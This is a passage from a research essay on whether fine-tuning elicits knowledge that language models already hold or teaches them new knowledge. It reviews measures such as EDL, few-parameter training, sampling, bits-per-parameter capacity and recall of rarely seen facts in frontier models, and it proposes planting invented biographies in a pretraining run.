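EDL also depends on loss, which can fall even when ability does not improve. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter model became much better at reasoning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out solutions fell. EDL would count the smaller models' better predictions as absorbed information, whether they came from reasoning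 or from familiarity with DeepSeek's style.

### Changing what the model knows beforehand

The best evidence for a diagnostic comes from changing a model's prior knowledge and checking whether the measurement changes with it. An early example, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), controlled whether pretraining gave a model a capability that was strongly or only weakly relevant to the later task. On a counting task, fine-tuning with the smaller of two learning rates worked well when the capability was strongly relevant. Success with a small learning rate might therefore be a sign of elicitation, though a cut-off would need testing on other tasks.

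*Bits That Count*, the companion study to Donoway and colleagues' theory, appeared at ICML in 2026. It measured EDL in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, and a single example was sometimes enough to bring out much of what a model could do.

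The Llama and Qwen results alone can't establish the diagnostic's accuracy, because the models' pretraining corpora are secret and nobody can check which tasks they covered. TinyStories-1B may be a better case, since its name suggests that it was trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories from which it would have learned little or no multiplication.

In the most important experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a task that drew on that skill. According to Donoway and colleagues, teaching the skill first reduced the information needed to learn the task by a factor of about 10 to 100. The way EDL changed with dataset size also switched from the pattern expected of teaching to the one expected of elicitation.

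This is good evidence that prior knowledge lowers EDL, because the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves. But a tester can't use it to set the cut-off for a different task, since tasks of different difficulty may need very different amounts of information whatever the model knows. Donoway and colleagues report how far the thresholds moved but not how many verdicts were right or wrong, so their summary gives neither a sensitivity nor a specificity.

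Besides supplying multiplication, the early teaching may have made the model better at handling numbers or giving short answers in general. A useful control would be to teach another copy of the model addition in the same notation. A similar fall in EDL would mean that knowing multiplication was not the main cause. The model had also learned multiplication recently, whereas something learned from scattered documents early in pretraining may be much harder to elicit. Deeb and Roger's work on unlearning suggests that models store facts from fine-tuning and pretraining differently.

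In another control, the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions, and EDL fell almost to zero. This confirms that training effort and memorization that fails to generalize do not by themselves produce a high EDL. The control can't show whether EDL separates elicitation from new learning, because shuffled answers produce neither.

*Bits That Count* also examined how much information fits into a small number of trained weights. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, performs worse than ordinary fine-tuning once EDL per trained weight passes about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching, according to Donoway and colleagues. With 10,000 trained weights, LoRA would start to fall behind at an EDL of about 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and more than 10,000 bits for teaching.

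In another study in their series, Allen-Zhu and Li used planted facts to estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The threshold for teaching is of the same order, which would make sense if the added weights were filling up with new knowledge. The threshold for elicitation is 20 to 200 times lower than 2 bits, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why performance suffers there. The comparison is rough, because Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is for whole models rather than weights added in fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues say the thresholds still lack a theoretical explanation.

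### A memorized fact that fine-tuning cannot extract

The theory paper does not discuss facts that a model has memorized but can't give in answer to a question. The following is an inference from the definition of EDL and uses the model trained on one fixed biography per person.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes this model on questions about the employers of 50,000 people and tests it on the rest. There are 263 possible employers, so a blind guess costs log₂ 263, or about 8 bits. Fine-tuning does not teach the model to get from a new name to the right employer. Each training question therefore costs about 8 bits when it first comes up, and so does each test question:

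EDL ≈ 50,000 × 8 − 50,000 × 8 = 0

The model would absorb a little information about the format and about which employers are common, but otherwise the result would be the same as for random answers. It would also be the same if the biographies had never been in the corpus, so EDL doesn't distinguish a stored but unextractable fact from one the model never saw.

EDL could even be negative. Allen-Zhu and Li's model learned the answers about people in the training half almost perfectly, and a model that has memorized its training answers may become confidently wrong about everyone else. If that raised the test loss to 10 bits, EDL would be −100,000 bits. Stopping training earlier would bring EDL back towards zero but would not reveal the stored employers.

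Zero is the correct value here, since fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing that helps with new people. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model had nothing stored. A benchmark made up only of tasks on which models improve, like the invented one above, would leave out such facts and so would not expose this error.

A different error could occur if more varied training eventually made the employers accessible. Suppose the loss on new names fell steadily from 8 bits to zero over 10,000 questions. EDL would be about 40,000 bits, which would suggest new learning even though every employer was in the pretraining corpus. Whether that conclusion is wrong would again depend on whether the ground-truth label covers the operation as well as the fact.

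### Training a handful of parameters

Instead of measuring absorbed information, researchers can limit how much a model is able to absorb. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, reports what happens when fine-tuning changes only a few randomly chosen parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. The measure is

gap recovered = (score with few trained parameters − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

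Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the model's original score and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning raised a score from 20% to 80%, recovering half the gap would mean reaching 50%. The share of the gap recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across several kinds of task and families of models.

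In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which reached 91% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. These 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text.

The argument from size is very strong for facts. One hundred 16-bit parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, enough to record about 200 of the randomly assigned employers. If training only these parameters let a model answer thousands of such questions correctly, nearly all the answers must have come from the original weights. The argument is weaker for skills, because 1,600 bits could describe a simple new rule.

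The 2025 study does not appear to have tested its method on models whose prior knowledge was known. Its abstract mentions no tasks deliberately included in or excluded from a training corpus, and it calls the method only "a potential route to distinguish elicitation from teaching". Morris and colleagues' Qwen model was trained on an undisclosed corpus, and Wu and colleagues had earlier found that a Qwen2.5 model had memorized some mathematics test questions. Neither result shows how much of the gap 100 parameters would recover when a model definitely lacks the skill. One way to find out would be to train a few of talkie's parameters to write Python.

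So few parameters may also be enough for another reason. Gan and Isola (2026) argue that many small changes to a large pretrained model's weights improve it at particular tasks, so trying random changes quickly finds one that helps. Such improvements are much rarer in small models. If one random change in 1,000 helped with a task, specifying it would take only about 10 bits. In that case, it isn't clear that the original model "had" the ability, since it might never have shown it, however many attempts it was given.

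A single cut-off for the number of trained parameters is therefore unlikely to work. The right cut-off depends on model size, as Gan and Isola's argument implies, and on the task. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), an image model needed more trainable dimensions to sort pictures into 100 classes than into 10, although its total number of parameters was almost the same. Eliciting a complicated ability might take more trained parameters than teaching a simple new one.

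### One right answer in 50

Another approach is to look for knowledge before any fine-tuning by asking a model the same question many times. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms. Each term has an arbitrary code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination.

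The model's default answer was right for 2.8% of the 800 terms tested. The model also gave 50 randomly sampled answers for each term, and it was counted as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right. It was then fine-tuned on all 800 terms for 20 epochs.

By the end of training, the model had learned 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. On average, the first group took 2.9 passes to learn and the second took 11.4. After adjusting for how common the terms and codes were in medical sources, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimated that latent knowledge made a code about 2.6 times as likely to be learned at any given point in training.

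The measure clearly predicts how fast a model learns. It is less certain whether it detects earlier learning, because Llama's corpus is secret. The researchers estimated what was in the corpus from the frequency of terms and codes in biomedical papers and the number of entries in medical databases. Llama learned codes faster if they were more common in papers, but the frequency of the terms made no clear difference. This indirectly supports the idea that Llama had already seen some of the codes, since a paper about ataxia usually has no reason to mention its code.

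Lucky guesses are probably not a serious problem for these codes. The catalogue has 18,961 terms, so 50 random guesses among the valid codes would include the right one only about 0.3% of the time. The same rule would be much less reliable for the invented biographies. A model guessing evenly among 263 employers would name the right one at least once in 50 attempts for 17% of people, including people it had never read about. On a question with four options, it would almost always guess right at least once. The rule can also miss real knowledge. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, all 50 attempts will fail about 60% of the time.

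Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also ran a test closer to elicitation. They trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes, and tested it on held-out terms. Of the 379 held-out codes the model got wrong at the start, it got only 5.8% right at some point during training. It was more likely to get a code right if it already had latent knowledge of it. Training on one arbitrary code should reveal little about another, so these gains are better candidates for elicitation than gains on the codes the model was trained on.

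Sampling is also an obvious way to apply Li and Liu's budget-based definition of elicitation. They distinguish behaviours that ordinary sampling produces, rare ones that appear with more attempts, and ones that require a series of unlikely steps. They say their concept has no single method of measurement. Someone would have to choose a budget and a method before testing the definition against a known case.

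### Which diagnostics have faced known cases

Some of the methods from earlier experiments have had a more direct test than the newer diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | Known cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EDL | A skill taught beforehand, and shuffled answers | Prior teaching cut the information needed 10 to 100 times |
| Few trained parameters | None reported | Accuracy unknown |
| One right answer in 50 samples | None | Predicts learning speed, but accuracy unknown |
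| Li and Liu's practical budget | None | No agreed measurement to score |
| Amount of training needed to relearn a subject | Filtered models and their twins | Fast or slow depending on the measure of performance |
| Retraining on some facts and testing on others | Invented birthdays, either suppressed or never learned | 83% for suppressed birthdays, at most 31% for unlearned ones |

Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains a model on some facts and tests it on others, has the clearest record of recovering the known answer. The method distinguished birthdays the model had stored from birthdays it had never seen, on a test where guessing would have given 25% accuracy. But it suits independent facts much better than skills such as programming and mathematics, for which a measure such as EDL would be most useful.

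## Whether small controlled experiments hold for frontier models

The largest model in the main biography experiments had 682 million parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026), from Moonshot AI, describes a model with 2.8 trillion, about 4,000 times as many. Frontier models also differ from the small ones in their training text and in how they answer questions, and any of these differences could change a result.

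| Difference | Small experiments | Frontier models | Finding it could overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Millions to a few billion | Up to trillions | Fine-tuning can't extract most facts from a single fixed biography |
| Variety of the corpus | Often one kind of text | Web pages, books and code in many languages | The same failure, because other text may teach the model to link facts to names |
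| Exposure to each fact | Often hundreds of times | Anywhere from once to millions of times | The model memorizes nearly every fact in its corpus |
| Training stages | Often documents first, questions later | Some questions and answers already in pretraining | Facts learned before any practice with questions are hard to extract |
| Reasoning | An immediate answer or one short step | Sometimes thousands of tokens before the answer | Models can't combine or reverse many of the facts they have stored |

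Web pages give the capital of France in countless wordings, so ordinary text already provides the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li had to create for their biographies. But a minor footballer's birthplace may appear only on one page and a few copies of it. If the biography results carry over, frontier models should have little trouble with common facts and fail mostly on rare ones.

### The biography failure in pretrained models

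Researchers can test part of this by taking an ordinary pretrained model and training it further on invented biographies. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with four models in *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*. Every biography gave five facts in the order shown here, and the scores count only exact answers to questions.

| Model | Birth date | Birth city | University | Major | Employer |
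|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 98% | 99% | 12% | 54% | 15% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 99% | 100% | 51% | 89% | 63% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 82% | 91% | 20% | 34% | 9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 98% | 95% | 36% | 73% | 66% |

Extensive pretraining on real text made the failure milder but did not prevent it. When Gao and colleagues swapped the positions of the facts, accuracy was still lower for facts further from the name, so the kind of fact was not the main cause. The university scores are probably too low. The smaller Llama scored 55% instead of 20% on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words, although some of that overlap may be only the word "University".

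Gao and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. When predicting a person's employer, the models gave most of the weight to nearby words such as "professional role" and to the facts between the person's name and the employer. The smaller models gave hardly any weight to the name, and the larger ones gave it somewhat more. This fits the shortcut that Allen-Zhu and Li had proposed. Gao and colleagues also randomly deleted words from the training text, mostly sparing those to which the larger model gave extra weight. This improved recall in both small and large models.

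Saito and colleagues found that their Llama 2 models had trouble with facts that came late in film summaries. They found the same problem with biographies of 3,000 invented people. Accuracy on birthdays fell when they moved the birthday sentence later in the biography, even though training mixed the biographies with questions.

Larger models clearly did better within both model families that Gao and colleagues tested, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Continued training also imitates pretraining imperfectly. It packs many repetitions of similar text into a short period at the end of training, whereas a fact in a production model's training data is usually scattered across documents among trillions of other tokens.

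### Rewriting text for production models

Developers now use rewriting, the remedy from the biography experiments, on a large scale. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia produced 2.1 trillion new tokens by applying five rewriting prompts to web pages of fairly high quality. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. Developers also rewrite text because they are running short of good text, so its use doesn't prove that rewriting makes facts extractable.

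*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a more direct comparison that Moonshot made while developing an earlier model. Moonshot trained an early checkpoint of the model on Wikipedia-style text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

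The last two rows best isolate the effect of variety, because both use rephrased text and about the same amount of training. Ten versions beat one by only 1.55 percentage points, and Moonshot reports a single score for each method, so some of that difference could be chance. The larger gain came from replacing the original with one rephrased version. The checkpoint may already have been trained on the original text, in which case the rewrite added a second wording. The rewrite may also have been clearer.

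The K2 result agrees with the biography experiments, but the gain is far smaller. We would expect a smaller gain if much of the web already states the same facts in other words and ordinary pretraining has already taught the model to link facts to names. SimpleQA also includes questions that the added text may not answer. Moonshot rephrased each of its large-scale corpora at most twice.

Other tests of repetition and rewriting have had mixed results. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated text with an equal amount of new text. Using Wikipedia text twice did little harm, but further repetition made the model substantially worse at predicting unseen text. Repeating mathematical text did less harm. These results measure only prediction, so they can't show whether the model could answer questions about what it had memorized.

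*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports no overall advantage from rewriting web text as questions and answers. The developers continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of real web text, rewritten text, or a mixture. Average scores on six benchmarks were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9% respectively. However, rewriting should help most with rare facts, which these benchmarks hardly test. They cover mathematics, programming, common sense and widely taught subjects.

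In a 100-billion-token trial for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia added synthetic questions and answers to the pretraining data. This raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%, but the score on the broader MMLU-Pro only from 64.8% to 66.6%. Nvidia generated the questions from the training portions of public datasets, so the model may have learned facts, practised recalling them or become familiar with this kind of test. Fine-tuning such a model on more questions might then produce little gain, because pretraining had already taught it much of how to use what it knows to answer them.

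### Two bits per parameter

A frontier model might also fail to answer because it has run out of room. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much room a model has by counting the bits in randomly generated facts. For N invented people, the amount stored is

bits stored = N · (log₂ N₀ − L_name) + N · (log₂ S₀ − L_facts)

N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of facts about a person. The losses L_name and L_facts measure, in bits, the uncertainty left in the trained model's predictions of a name and of the facts that go with it. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio.

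Log₂ S₀ is about 47.6 bits per person. A model that has perfectly learned 10 million people still can't predict which of them a new biography will describe, so L_name is log₂ 10,000,000. The names therefore add log₂ (160 million / 10 million) = 4 bits per person. The total for all 10 million people is about 516 million bits, which would take roughly 258 million parameters at 2 bits each.

In models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best capacity ratio was consistently about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. No model exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, the ratio fell to about 1. Rounding each trained parameter to 8 bits did not lower the ratio, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.

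The ratio was also close to 2 when each person had only one fixed text, although fine-tuning can extract almost none of those facts. Capacity therefore measures how much a model can store, and much of that could be facts the model can't use to answer questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. At the same ratio of 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would have room for 5.6 trillion bits, 400 times as much. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In the small experiments, dividing a model into 32 experts lowered capacity by a factor of only 1.3, but Kimi K3 has 896 experts.

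Other estimates differ. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Even by the less favourable estimate, the largest current models have enough parameters to store a great many facts.

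A model may still leave much of that capacity unused. When seven eighths of the training tokens were "junk" unrelated to the facts under test, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Starting every useful text with a marker, much like the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

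Applying the worst of these figures to Kimi K3 gives a capacity of 2.8 trillion × 1 bit / 20 = 140 billion bits, still ten times the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. The calculation extrapolates from small models to one 5,600 times as large, and many facts appear far fewer than 100 times in a real corpus. But it suggests that frontier models are more likely to lack a fact because it appeared too rarely in their training data than because they had no capacity to store it.

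### Facts that frontier models store but don't recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and their results fit this prediction. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall did not keep pace with encoding, and the share of facts that a Gemma model had encoded but could not recall without reasoning rose as high as 40%.

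Recall failures were also concentrated in rarer facts, as the biography experiments would suggest. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Pages | Facts encoded | Encoded facts recalled without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Most visited fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least visited fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |

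Page visits are only a rough guide to what the training corpus contained. A page with few readers may have copies all over the web, and nobody outside Google can count how many wordings of each fact were in Gemini's training data. Developers are also especially likely to include Wikipedia, so the results may not apply to facts that appear only in an old forum post or a little-known scientific paper.

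The recall criterion also covers reversed questions, so some of these failures come from the reversal curse. Rewording the questions made no significant difference for any model, which suggests that unfamiliar phrasing was not the main obstacle.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) looked for recall failures without using a source passage. They gave a model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. In 13 of their 16 open models, this corrected 40 to 50% of the wrong answers to English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. The share was no lower in the largest models, which had 70 and 72 billion parameters. A random first token lowered accuracy.

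The first token of a name can rule out most other names, so a model given that token might sometimes guess the rest. To check for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that fit the same type of answer and had been assigned the same probability by the model. The models continued more confidently from the correct tokens, so they seem to have recognized them.

### What reasoning recovers

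When Calderon and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering, the models recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mainly helped the models work out answers from other facts or guess better. Gemini 3 Pro's recall improved by 20.1 percentage points for the rarer facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. The strongest models still failed to recall 11 to 12% of all facts.

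*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps even with questions that involve no calculation or intermediate step, such as where a band first played. The first is that Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited from the additional computation, even when the text was meaningless. With its reasoning replaced by the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, the model scored 26.2% on a verified version of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The benefit shrank when the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens.

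They then extracted the facts from the model's real reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. Giving the model a short list of the remaining facts, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the improvement in how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Related facts apparently help the model recall the one it needs. False facts can also mislead it, since reasoning that contained them was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

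Allen-Zhu and Li's small models had gained nothing from such padding, so that result did not carry over. Reasoning might even get around the original biography failure, since a model that has memorized a single fixed biography could recite it from the person's name and then pick out the employer. Whether such a fact counts as extractable would then depend on whether the tester lets the model reason and whether the model has learned this method.

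Training can teach models to search their own knowledge better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't do this as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions improves it. When a current model fails to recall a fact, the cause may therefore be how it searches its knowledge, which further training would change.

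### How far the trends extend

The available trends suggest that larger models store more and that extraction improves with size, but they don't indicate that recall failures disappear. Filtering also became more effective in Rathi and Radford's larger models, and the historical models behind talkie slowly got better at writing Python as training scaled up.

Most of these trends rest on a few models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Larger models often train on more text, so comparing models within a family can't separate the effects of size and exposure. A test can also become too easy to reveal a limit. Once models encode 95 to 98% of a set of Wikipedia facts, improvement on that set is weak evidence about the much larger number of obscure facts outside it. Exact thresholds, such as how many wordings make a fact extractable, are the least reliable to extrapolate because they already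 varied with the surrounding text in the small experiments.

### Planting facts in a production run

A developer could answer many of these questions by planting invented people in the corpus of a large model. Suppose it created 14,000 people and divided them into seven groups of 2,000. In three groups, each person would have one fixed biography, repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times. In another three, each person would have the same number of biographies, but with new wording and a new order each time. The last group would stay out of the corpus. At 73 tokens per biography, as in the original experiment, this would require

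2 × 2,000 × (10 + 100 + 1,000) × 73 ≈ 324 million tokens

This is about 0.002% of the 15.5 trillion tokens in *Kimi K2*'s pretraining, so it would add negligible compute and the facts would take up almost none of the model's capacity.

After pretraining, the developer would give the model the beginning of each biography to see which facts it had stored. The developer would then fine-tune the model on questions about half the people in each group and test it on the other half, both with and without reasoning. The model's score on the group left out of the corpus would show how often it guessed correctly. With 1,000 test people per group, the margin of error for each score would be about 3 percentage points at most, small enough to detect differences similar in size to those in the original experiment.

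If the biography failure holds at this scale, the model will complete the fixed biographies but fail most questions about the facts in them, however often it saw the text. If it instead answers these questions well, real text about real people may have had the same effect as the "celebrities" in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, and frontier models' trouble with rare facts would need another explanation, such as too few exposures. If the model does well only when it reasons, that would suggest a recall problem that more computation can solve.

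Several details could spoil the experiment. Developers usually remove duplicate documents, so they would have to add the biographies after that step and keep them out of any automatic rewriting. They would need to spread the copies evenly through training, or record where each one appeared, because late exposure may have a different effect. They would also have to check that no real people had the invented names, and keep the biographies private until testing was over so that no copies reached the web.

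The proposal is more realistic because the developer would not have to publish the rest of the corpus. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 model releases and found that only three adequately documented the mix of subjects in their pretraining data, and that none of the 41 met its standard for reporting overlap between training and test data. Outside researchers could first try the experiment with a fully open project such as *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Kimi K2 and has published its training data and code.

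Analysts could use the same model to test the elicitation diagnostics. Without knowing which group a person belonged to, they could measure EDL or sample 50 answers, then compare their verdicts with the records of what was planted. Skills would be harder to test this way, because even if a developer planted invented functions, the model could learn how to combine them from ordinary code in the corpus.
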